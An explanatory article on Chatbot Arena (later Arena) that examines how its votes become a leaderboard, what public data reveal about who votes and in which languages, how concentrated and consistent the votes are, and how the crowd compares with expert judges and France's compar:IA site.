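# Who votes on Chatbot Arena and what they ask

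## How does Chatbot Arena turn votes into a ranking?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two large language models, read their answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to compute a score for each model and publishes a ranking, called the leaderboard, which AI companies, researchers and news outlets cite widely. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then, in January 2026, to Arena.

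Unlike most tests of language models, Arena has no fixed list of questions and no answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the site's founders describe their method, gives two main reasons for this: fixed questions can end up in the training data of the models being tested, and many everyday requests have no single right answer. So visitors to the site both ask the questions and judge the answers. This makes the ranking something like an opinion poll, whose result depends partly on who takes part.

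### One battle, from prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena can type any prompt, such as a programming problem, a request for a poem or "hi". Arena picks two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor can vote for either answer, "tie" or "both are bad", or send follow-up messages to the same two models before voting. Arena shows the models' names after the vote. One comparison, with its vote, is called a battle. A vote for one of the two answers is called a decisive vote.

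Chatbot Arena hides the models' names so that a brand's reputation cannot sway the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword search to remove conversations that named a model or its maker.

Voting is unpaid and optional. In a June 2025 introduction for new visitors, LMArena described this as an advantage because people who vote out of genuine interest give better votes. That may be true, but it also means that Arena's voters select themselves, and they may not resemble chatbot users who never visit the site.

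Users can continue the conversation after a vote, and Arena then draws two new models for the next message. LMArena explained in 2025 that both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation history. After a "tie" or "both are bad" vote, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. One continuous conversation is called an evaluation session and can include many votes, all of which count. In data from April to July 2025, about 70 percent of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

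Later votes test models under slightly different conditions, because the models are continuing a conversation that other models began. When LMArena counted all votes instead of only first votes, Google's Gemini models scored lower and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first and second vote when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model.

Arena also lets visitors pick both models by name or chat with a single model. Until 2026, neither mode affected the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), this partly changed on 12 May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from single-model chats it had converted into battles between two randomly drawn models. It had been converting 10 percent of single-model chats this way since March.

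### From student project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in April 2023 under LMSYS, a research collective. By July they had about 53,000 votes on 22 models from 19,000 network addresses, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users on 50 models by January 2024. The project moved to its own website that September, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The founders turned it into a company in May 2025, with $100 million in seed funding, and renamed it Arena on 28 January 2026. At the time, the company claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. It makes money by selling evaluations to businesses, including developers whose models it ranks.

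Arena now runs separate leaderboards for images, video, web search and other uses, so vote totals depend on which leaderboards are counted. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes across the whole platform and more than 10 million monthly visitors (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). The text leaderboard had far fewer votes, with 9,241,799 on 427 models as of 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

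### The arithmetic of the score

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The method gives each language model a single number, the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the scale that Arena uses, which comes from the Elo ratings of chess players, the chance that model A beats model B is:

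P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If models A and B have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of winning a decisive vote. If A leads by 50 points, its chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), so it should win about 57 percent of the decisive votes between the two, or odds of roughly 4 to 3. Each additional 50 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 100 points means odds of about 16 to 9, or 64 percent.

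A computer finds the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. An unexpected loss lowers a model's score more than an expected one does. The calculation uses all the votes at once, whereas a classic Elo system adjusts ratings after each game. Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), but LMArena's *FAQ* still called the method Elo in January 2026.

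The top models on the leaderboard are close to evenly matched. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon, so it would be expected to win about 51 percent of decisive votes between the two. Against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, it would be expected to win about 55 percent. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should beat the leader in about 22 percent of decisive votes.

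Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave them unchanged, so Arena has to set the overall level by convention. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scored every other model relative to it.

Each score also comes with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in a limited number of votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a software package released in December 2025, includes an example based on votes from mid-2025. In that example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Grok 4 has 1,093 (1,078 to 1,108) and OpenAI's o3 has 1,079 (1,073 to 1,086). Chiang and colleagues ranked one model below another only if its whole interval was lower, so under their rule Grok 4 and o3 would share second place. Since November 2025, Arena has instead given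 each model a unique rank by score, along with a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

These intervals indicate only how far a score might move if Arena collected another batch of votes from the same crowd, asking the same mix of questions. A different crowd could move the score well outside the interval, and collecting more votes from the existing crowd would not change that.

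### What the calculation corrects for

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation, they needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, compared with 6,800 with random pairing. LMArena has also favoured new models and top-ranked models, partly because visitors want to try them, as its *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) explains.

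Uneven pairing can distort the scores because the Bradley–Terry assumption holds only roughly. A model can do well against one rival and unexpectedly badly against another of the same strength. One set of scores has to fit all the pairs as well as it can, and the pairs that Arena shows most often would influence it most. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each vote by the probability that Arena serves that pair. If one pair appears in nine of every hundred battles and another in only one, a vote on the rarer pair counts nine times as much, so both pairs have the same total influence.

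There is some doubt about how well this works in practice. The Michigan researchers tested how well several rating systems predicted held-back votes from Arena and a second dataset. Michigan Engineering reports that Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was usually the most consistent. The code LMArena released later that year adds a weighting for models with few battles, aimed at much the same weakness.

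Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of headings, bold type and lists. To correct for this, LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control" in August 2024, which adds these features to the formula so that their effect can be separated from the model's score. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini then fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A score gap on a style-controlled leaderboard therefore predicts how often voters would prefer one model to another when their answers are similar in length and layout.

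Arena used the same technique when it began including votes from converted chats in May 2026. It had found that voters in those battles leaned towards the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier part of the chat came from the same company's models. The formula now has a term for each effect.

### What it leaves as it is

Arena makes no comparable correction for voters or prompts. The estimator of Chiang and colleagues weights each vote only according to the pair of models compared, so someone who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once, and a topic that fills a third of the battles has about a third of the influence on the result. Arena removes some duplicate prompts, but it does not adjust the mix of voters or topics to match any outside population.

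The mix of prompts can change the gap between two models even if the models and voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose a model wins 70 percent of decisive votes against a rival on coding prompts and 45 percent on everything else. If coding makes up a fifth of the battles, the two models tie overall. If coding makes up two fifths, the first model wins 55 percent overall, which the formula converts into a lead of about 35 points. That is slightly more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

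The mix of prompts shifted when Arena began to count converted chats, which it said contain longer queries, harder prompts, and more coding and instruction following than ordinary battles. Arena corrected for the two biases in voting but did not adjust for the new mix of prompts, and it warned that scores might move slightly.

Chiang and colleagues tested a check on the voters themselves. It compares the votes from one network address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flags the address once the differences add up. They ran it on 25 users picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless input and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. A filter like this can catch some junk, but it isn't designed to make the remaining voters representative, and Chiang and colleagues do not claim that they are. The team expected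 the users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts from a chat website may differ from the work people give language models elsewhere.

An Arena score is therefore an average over the people who voted and the questions they happened to ask. How well it represents anyone else's preferences depends on who those people were and what they asked, and finding that out requires the underlying data.

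### The public data

Arena has published its votes in batches, beginning with 33,000 conversations in July 2023. Four later datasets matter most for studying voters and prompts.

| Data | Period | Votes | What it records about voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that Chiang and colleagues analysed | April 2023 to January 2024 | 243,329 | A total of 90,051 users |
| Battle log | To August 2024 | About 1.8 million | A voter identifier |
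| First large conversation release | June to August 2024 | About 100,000 | A voter identifier |
| Second large conversation release | 17 April to 25 July 2025 | About 140,000 | No voter identifier, only a code for each evaluation session |

The voter identifier is a scrambled code that Arena derives from a network address, which lets researchers count the votes from one address without learning the address. It doesn't correspond exactly to one person, because people change networks and households share them. The session code in the 2025 data is even less reliable for identifying voters. It links only the votes within one conversation, so a visitor who opens a new conversation looks like a new visitor. None of the four gives a voter's age, country or occupation.

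Newer releases do not fill the gap. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its published leaderboards, but this contains only scores and ranks, not individual votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Search Arena*, released over 24,000 paired conversations with models that search the web, but these belong to a separate leaderboard with its own kind of question. None of the research posts that Arena (2026) listed from November 2025 to October 2026 announces a new batch of text battles. The most recent large body of public prompt texts thus dates from July 2025, and the most recent voter identifiers date from August 2024. In August 2024 the battle log held about a fifth of the votes that the text leaderboard counted in November 2026.

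## What is known about who the voters are?

Nobody outside the company can say for certain who Arena's voters are, because the public data doesn't include their ages, countries or occupations. In a March 2024 policy, LMSYS promised to periodically release a fifth of the votes, along with the prompts, the answers and the names of the models. The policy didn't list any information about the voters.

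The company may hold more information about voters than it publishes. The October 2025 version of LMArena's *Privacy Policy* listed city, country, postal code and age among the data the company might collect, and Arena's *Privacy Policy* still listed city and country of residence in August 2026. But companies tend to write such policies broadly, and Arena asks new members for very little. According to *How to Create an Account in Arena* (Arena, 2026), people can sign up with a Google account or a working email address, and giving a name is optional.

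Accounts are also optional and don't match people exactly. Arena can't merge two accounts, so someone who signs up twice remains two users. A visitor without an account keeps their chat history only in the browser they last used, as Arena (2026) explains in *How to Recover Chat History in Arena*.

### What the company has said about its users

The company's figure of 5 million monthly users in 150 countries comes from a January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*, which also reported more than 60 million conversations a month. The release does not include user counts by country, so most users could live in just one.

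The figure covers the whole platform, including people who came to make images or chat with a single model and never voted on a text answer. So does the figure of 10 million monthly visitors that Angelopoulos reported in June 2026. Arena's own summary of that post calls them "users", so the company's statistics may not distinguish between visitors and users.

Angelopoulos gave more detail in a Latent Space podcast interview, *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), recorded at a conference in late 2025. He said that 25 percent of the people on the platform "do software for a living", while people in medicine, law, finance and creative marketing made up single-digit percentages of users. He also said that about half of users were logged in.

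When the interviewer asked how he knew, Angelopoulos said that the company either surveys its users or analyses their prompts. These methods can give quite different results. A survey counts only the people who choose to respond, which Angelopoulos warned can introduce bias. An analysis of prompts can easily misclassify a student with a programming assignment as a professional. He did not say which method produced the 25 percent, or how many people it covered.

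Even so, a quarter is many times the share of software workers in any national workforce. If the figure is even roughly right, programmers make up a far larger share of Arena's users than of the general public. It is less clear whether their share is also larger than among users of other chatbots, since programmers probably use chatbots more than most people do. The figure is also a share of users, not of votes, and some users vote much more often than others.

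The public data do not record voters' sex, and the company's published figures do not break users down by it. Bloggers sometimes give figures such as 80 percent male, which may be close to the truth but are guesses.

### What researchers have assumed

Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers". This deserves some weight because the founders knew their site well, but they did not measure who their users were.

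Caoui (2025) makes a similar assumption in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, an economics paper that uses Arena votes. He describes the users as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, but he doesn't measure this either. He writes that such people may notice small differences in quality or formatting that others overlook. If so, his estimates of how much consumers gain from better models would be too high.

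Caoui partly corrected for unusual prompts by adjusting the mix of topics to match statistics that OpenAI researchers had published on what people ask ChatGPT. He could not adjust for unusual voters in the same way, because the data don't include occupation, age or country. He argues that the votes are still worth studying because Arena's users are probably heavy users of chatbots, who account for a real part of consumer demand. That is plausible, but it also rests on his impression of who the users are.

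Arena describes its community much more broadly, as ranging from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers and everyday users. It doesn't say what share each group makes up, and the description could fit almost any large website. Arena also uses its access to "real users" to sell evaluations, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how varied its users are.

The descriptions may also fit different periods, and the founders' expectation could have been right in early 2024 but wrong by 2026. When Chiang and colleagues wrote their paper, the site received one or two thousand votes a day. It has since grown enormously, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how Arena's voters judge the same models over time, calls those voters "a large and changing public".

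### How a chatbot user becomes a voter

Voters have not been measured directly, but each of them had to hear of Arena, visit it, enter a battle and then vote. People drop out at every stage, and those who continue may differ from those who leave.

People who follow AI news are the most likely to hear of the site. Chiang and colleagues wrote that they kept the community engaged through leaderboard updates, blog posts, data releases and tweets. They saw votes jump whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard. AI companies also publicize the site by quoting their Arena rankings when they announce a model.

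In August 2025, Google tested an image model on the site under the codename "Nano Banana", and it drew attention from far beyond the site's usual audience. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the number of users rises sharply at moments like this, but that the new users can leave just as easily. Many of those who came for Nano Banana presumably wanted to make pictures, and it is unclear how many went on to vote on text.

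The main reason to visit is free access to models. The site offered more than 50 by January 2024, and the company still pays to run them. Most people already use chatbots for free. Caoui cites a *Financial Times* report that only about 5 percent of ChatGPT users have a subscription. But Arena also offers a choice of models from many companies, including unreleased ones that developers test there under codenames. Angelopoulos said that the community loves this.

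Early access appeals most to people who care which model they are using, which is consistent with voters being hobbyists and researchers. But free access may also attract people who want a leading model and can't afford one, such as students or people in poorer countries. There are no data on how large either group is.

Users have to agree that their conversations can become public, and Arena advises them not to include sensitive information. These terms may keep away people with confidential questions, such as a doctor asking about a patient or a lawyer asking about a client's contract, while making no difference to a hobbyist with a riddle.

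Someone who already has a favourite model can skip the battles and chat with that model directly. Arena encourages battles by putting its codenamed models in battle mode and, by April 2026, by requiring visitors to log in to use direct chat or to pick two models by name. Battle mode was not on the list of features that required an account, so the login rule may bring casual visitors into battles, including people who only wanted a quick answer.

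In May 2026, Arena decided to count votes from some converted single-model chats, which also adds voters who would have skipped battle mode. These voters have accounts, because direct chat requires a login. They are more likely to be regular users, since the main benefits of an account are saved history and higher usage limits. Angelopoulos said that saved history had done a lot to bring users back.

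Voting is the last step and is unpaid, so someone who only wants an answer can read it and leave without voting. Arena names the models only after the vote, which gives people who are curious about which model wrote which answer a reason to vote. Others may vote to influence the ranking, which Angelopoulos has encouraged by comparing participation to democracy.

Two rough comparisons suggest that many people visit Chatbot Arena without voting. Chiang and colleagues reported over a million visitors by March 2024, using Google Analytics, and 90,051 users in their voting data by January. That is about one voter for every eleven visitors, although the two counts use different methods and end two months apart. Angelopoulos reported 82 million votes in June 2026, compared with a total of over 700 million conversations, or about 12 votes for every 100 conversations. This ratio understates how often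 people vote when they can, because many of the conversations were direct chats, which don't offer a vote.

Arena's voters could differ greatly from chatbot users as a whole even if no single step is very selective. As an invented example, suppose that 5 percent of chatbot users write software for a living, and that they are one and a half times as likely as other users to take each of the four steps. They would then be about five times as likely to become voters (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5), and would make up about 21 percent of voters.

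### What the languages of the prompts suggest

The best public evidence of where voters come from is the language they write in. Published figures for English cover three sets of votes. Chiang and colleagues give the first, and Caoui calculated the other two from the public releases.

| Period | Votes | Share in English | Which votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to January 2024 | 243,329 | 77% | Votes since the site opened |
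| June to August 2024 | 106,134 | 54.3% | Public release |
| April to July 2025 | 135,634 | 52.5% | Public release, including later votes in a session |

In the earliest set, Chinese came second with 5 percent. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2 percent, and the remaining votes were spread over a total of 149 languages. The later sets have no equally detailed breakdown. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports over 100 languages for 2025 and charts the 15 most common, but the text gives a rough share only for English. Researchers could work out the other languages' shares from the released conversations.

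In these samples, the share of votes in languages other than English doubled from 23 percent to about 46 percent in less than a year and then barely changed, but the samples are not fully comparable. The 77 percent figure for English is an average over nine months, so the English share may already have been lower by the end of that period. The later figures come from public releases, which contain only some of the votes from their periods. If the selection favoured some languages, the shares would be off.

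The share of votes in English in 2025 was similar under two ways of counting. Caoui counted every vote and found 52.5 percent. LMArena counted only the first vote from each session on its redesigned site, which prevents a few very long sessions from distorting the shares, and found slightly more than half.

The 23-point fall in the English share of votes between the first two periods is too large to be chance, since each figure is based on more than 100,000 votes. Differences in how the samples were put together could explain some of it, but only a very lopsided selection could explain all of it, so the English share of Arena's votes probably did fall. The 1.8-point fall between 2024 and 2025 is much less certain, because a small change in the selection of votes could explain it.

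Language is still a poor guide to where a voter lives. An English prompt could come from London, Lagos or Bangalore, or from a programmer in Berlin who finds that models work better in English. A Spanish prompt could come from Spain, Mexico or the United States. So although half of the votes are in English, the share of voters who live in English-speaking countries could be well below half.

People also write in languages they do not normally speak, for example to practise or to test a model. Language-identification software can also be wrong, especially about short prompts. One table of prompts from a French site similar to Arena lists 259 as Latin, more than the 234 listed as Portuguese. Some visitors may have been studying Latin, or the software may have mislabelled other text. In both cases, the language is weak evidence of where the person was from.

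Language is an even weaker guide to voters' class, education or occupation. A retired teacher and a software engineer in São Paulo would both appear as Portuguese speakers. A growing share of votes in other languages also doesn't mean that voters have become more typical of the public, since the new voters could be AI enthusiasts from more countries.

### The French government's arena

The site with the Latin prompts is compar:IA, which the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. It works much like Arena, and its first version was based on Arena's code. It is a useful comparison because its organisers set out to reach different people.

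The government built compar:IA because there was little French data for training language models. French made up only 0.16 percent of the text used to train Meta's widely used Llama 2 model, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), the team's account of the project. Data on which answers French speakers prefer were even scarcer. In an earlier LMSYS release of a million conversations, 1.5 percent were in French. The site also aims to educate the public by showing that there are many different models and displaying an estimate of the energy each answer used.

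By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had recorded more than 300,000 unique visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. French accounted for 89 percent of the prompts whose language the team reports, and English for 9 percent. The site's design is similar to Arena's, but it attracted a very different mix of languages because a different organisation ran it and promoted it to a different audience.

Much of this promotion went through schools, universities and public institutions. The team runs workshops and talks, and more than 1,400 people have registered for materials to lead *Les Duels de l'IA*, a group activity in which participants discuss the models' answers. PIX, a national platform for learning and certifying digital skills, has made compar:IA part of its AI course. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through PIX in 2026, five times the total number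 of visitors it had received by February.

The prompts appear to reflect this audience. Science and technology was the largest category, at about 18 percent of the total, followed by education at 14 percent. Termignon and colleagues suggest that heavy use in schools and universities may explain this.

They acknowledge that their users may be unrepresentative. Participation is voluntary, and they believe that their users lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. They add that recruiting through educational and institutional networks reinforces this. The site is a public service designed for people who know nothing about language models, and it avoids technical language and requires no account, but people still have to want to use it.

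Still, this is a judgement, not a measurement, like the one the founders of Chatbot Arena made in 2024. compar:IA does not ask for age, profession, education or location, partly to protect privacy and partly to keep the site simple. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't compare the preferences of different groups or adjust the results to match the French population. They also suspect that professional uses are rare on the site, since people who know their prompts may be published are reluctant to enter confidential work.

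They point out that users receive no payment, badges or rankings, and take this as a sign that the data reflect spontaneous public interest. That may be true of people who find the site on their own, but students who use it for a course have not volunteered in the same sense. Course use could make the sample more representative in one respect, because a whole class includes people with no interest in AI. It would also tilt the sample towards the young, and no one could tell from the public data by how much.

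Termignon and colleagues are considering asking users optional questions, such as how familiar they are with AI. Only willing users would answer, but their answers would allow a first comparison between enthusiasts and everyone else. Researchers generally have to recruit and pay participants themselves to get a sample designed to match a population.

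## How many votes does each person cast, and how steady are their judgements?

Most people who vote on Arena do so only a few times, while a small group casts a large share of the votes. The best figures come from the battle log that ends in August 2024. Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu counted 491,867 voter identifiers in its 1,795,852 battles from May 2023 onwards, or about 3.7 votes per identifier, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

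The number of votes per identifier varies widely around that average. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed the 1,260,967 battles between models that did not change during the period, and found that the most active 1 percent of identifiers cast 22 percent of the votes. These roughly 4,000 identifiers averaged 69 votes each, while the remaining 99 percent averaged 2.5. The 6 percent of identifiers that voted over a span of at least a month cast 29 percent of the votes.

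The pattern goes back to the site's first months. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 33,000 battles from April to June 2023, with votes from about 13,000 network addresses. Only 42 of those addresses had 50 or more votes, but together they accounted for 4,321 votes, or about 13 percent of the total.

Occasional voters cast most of the votes, but heavy voters cast enough to change a close ranking. If the most active 1 percent chose model A over model B in 60 percent of their decisive votes and everyone else split evenly, A would win 52.2 percent overall. This would give A a lead of about 15 rating points, roughly twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

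Heavy voters seem harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared votes on the same pairs of models in the same month, and found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to choose "both are bad". It is unclear whether heavy voters' favourite models differ much from everyone else's.

Extra votes from people who already vote a lot make Arena's leaderboard less representative, though they may make it more reliable. Arena nevertheless tells visitors that the more they vote, the more "reliable and representative" the leaderboard becomes.

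### Addresses are not people

These figures count network addresses, which can make voting look either more or less concentrated than it is. If thirty students in a computer lab share an address and each vote twice, they can look like one person with 60 votes. But someone who votes at home, at work and on a phone can look like three people, and internet providers sometimes give a customer a new address. The public data do not show which effect is larger.

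The same problem affects the count of returning voters. Someone who votes every week from a phone may be counted as several new voters, and two students who use the same university network a month apart may be counted as one returning voter.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that Arena limits how many votes one address can cast in a day. This restrains heavy voters, but it could also turn away people who share an address with many other voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the ranking, lists the same limit among Arena's safeguards, along with software to block bots.

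Those safeguards don't guarantee that a person cast every vote. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that got past the bot checks, sent 100 prompts to the site and voted on the answers. They had it vote "tie" to avoid distorting the ranking.

### Many votes from one conversation

The 2025 data group votes by evaluation session, not by voter. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session. Each session has only one first vote, so sessions averaged about 1.4 votes.

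The average number of votes per person could be higher, because one person can start many sessions. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) treat each vote as a separate user for simplicity, though they acknowledge that one person may have cast several.

LMArena assumes that all votes in a session generally come from one person discussing one topic, so it counted each session once when it described the prompts. In the scores, however, it counts every vote, so the longest session counts 118 times.

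Votes from one session also carry less information than the same number of votes from different people. A person who likes short answers will probably favour them throughout a conversation. The method Chiang and colleagues describe treats each vote as independent, which can make the confidence intervals too narrow.

Under a standard formula from survey statistics, if each group contributes m votes and votes within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1) × r times what it would be for independent votes. With ten votes per session and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so the confidence interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. The effect on Arena is probably smaller on average, since most of its votes are first votes.

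### Voters became harder to please

A decisive vote only requires comparing the two answers, whereas a voter who chooses "both are bad" is judging them against some standard of what is acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied whether these two kinds of judgement changed over time.

Models on Arena come and go, so a simple count of "both are bad" votes would mix changes in the voters with changes in the models. To avoid this, the analysis used only models with fixed versions, either dated versions that a company promises not to change or models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are public. This left 106 models and 2,231 pairs.

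They then estimated the trend within each pair, using what statisticians call fixed effects:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for this pair + monthly change × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own baseline. If one pair's share of "both are bad" votes goes from 10 to 12 percent in a month and another's goes from 30 to 32 percent, the estimated rise is two percentage points. The estimate would be the same if the second pair appeared much more often in the later month, although the overall average would rise by more.

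| What Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad" votes on the same pair of models | +1.71 |
| The same, within voter identifiers seen over at least a month | +1.90 |
| The same, for one identifier judging one pair more than a month apart | +2.30 |
| "Both are bad" among identifiers' first recorded votes, by date of arrival | +1.25 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes, January to August 2024 | 0.00 |

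The average share of "both are bad" votes on these pairs was 17.1 percent, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Few pairs stayed on the site for long, and 92 percent of the votes date from 2024, so the trend combines many short, overlapping records. But fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on average.

The crowd seems to have become harsher both because its members changed their minds and because harsher people joined. Votes under the same identifiers became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu argue that people had become used to better AI, including newcomers who had used it elsewhere. That fits the results, but the newcomers could also have been a different kind of person, and we can't tell from the data.

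There is good evidence that harder prompts were not the main cause of the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for language, topic, difficulty and length of conversation, and 1.30 on easy English prompts with no follow-up messages. However, the log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so the difficulty labels could have missed some changes.

Companies can also change how they run a model without changing its version. Such changes often affect the length of answers, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis on eight models whose answer lengths stayed stable, and found a rise of 1.16 points. The voting page itself changed 56 times, and when they compared only votes cast between one change and the next, the rise was 1.03 points.

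On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log, traffic jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped too. The surge may have brought in a different group of voters. Without that week, the rise is 1.56 points a month.

### Stable rankings and shifting standards

Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier than their use of "both are bad", which rose by about 14 points over seven months of 2024. The stronger model won 66.5 percent of decisive votes in that period, with no trend. Allowing for chance, its share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points. Choices were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered.

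The average could also stay stable while individual pairs changed in opposite directions. Still, the results suggest that rising standards had little effect on the models' ranking in 2024, because Arena ranks models by comparing them, and voters who rejected more answers still picked the same winners about as often when they did choose.

Voters' rising standards can shrink the gaps between models' scores, depending on how the calculation treats votes with no winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted each "tie" and "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model in their ratings. Under that rule, a model that wins two thirds of decisive votes leads by about 75 points if 64 percent of votes are decisive and by about 58 points if half are, but the order of the models stays the same. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only decisive votes, the ratings were almost perfectly correlated with the originals.

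The share of "both are bad" votes is much harder to compare across dates, because voters became stricter as the models improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to win about 78 percent of the time against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4 percent of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024.

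Of eighteen unchanged models with enough votes, seventeen received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the change they had measured on pairs of other models, the average rise fell to 0.19 points. A company that tracked only its own unchanged model could therefore have mistaken stricter voting for a decline in the model. Unchanged models can serve as a reference for how strict voters are at a given time.

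### How often experts agree with the crowd

Voters can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if they like confident answers and never check the facts. To check voters' judgements, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had experts rejudge 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The experts were graduate students at Berkeley who did not know which model had written each answer. Chiang and colleagues asked them to check facts with a search engine, and each comparison took three to five minutes on average.

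| | Battles against Llama 2 13B | Battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer. They attribute the remaining gap between the crowd and the experts mainly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. They conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

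Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because the matches were uneven. The crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81.2 percent of battles, and the first expert did so in 89.4 percent. Two people who picked GPT-4 Turbo at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75 percent of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75), slightly more than the actual 72.8 percent. For the other three comparisons between the crowd and an expert, chance agreement would be 67 to 73 percent, and actual agreement was 74 to 83 percent. These estimates are rough because they ignore ties.

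The experts also gave GPT-4 Turbo a bigger lead over Llama 2 13B than the crowd did. The crowd's preferences correspond to a lead of about 254 points on Arena's scale, and the two experts' preferences correspond to leads of 329 and 370. Random mistakes by some voters could explain the difference, since such mistakes pull a one-sided result towards an even split.

Close matches are probably harder to judge. *BrowserArena* (2025) describes a similar test of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. When new judges compared the same pairs of attempts, their majority choice matched the original vote on 63.2 percent of tasks. Individual judges agreed with one another 57.6 percent of the time, or 83 percent with ties left out, so much of the disagreement was about whether there was a winner.

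The Berkeley test checks whether voters judge answers accurately, not whether they represent chatbot users in general. Graduate students at the founders' university are much like the hobbyists and researchers Chiang and colleagues expected among their voters, so the students' agreement with the crowd is weak evidence of what a nurse or a retired teacher would prefer.

### Careless votes

Some voters may click a button without reading either answer. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with a public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models. They replaced some of the votes with random ones, recalculated the ranking and tracked three models.

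| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10 percent random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Llama 2 13B fell two places at 5 percent but rose five at 10 percent, which suggests that chance played a large part. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so a few changed results could move any of them past its neighbours.

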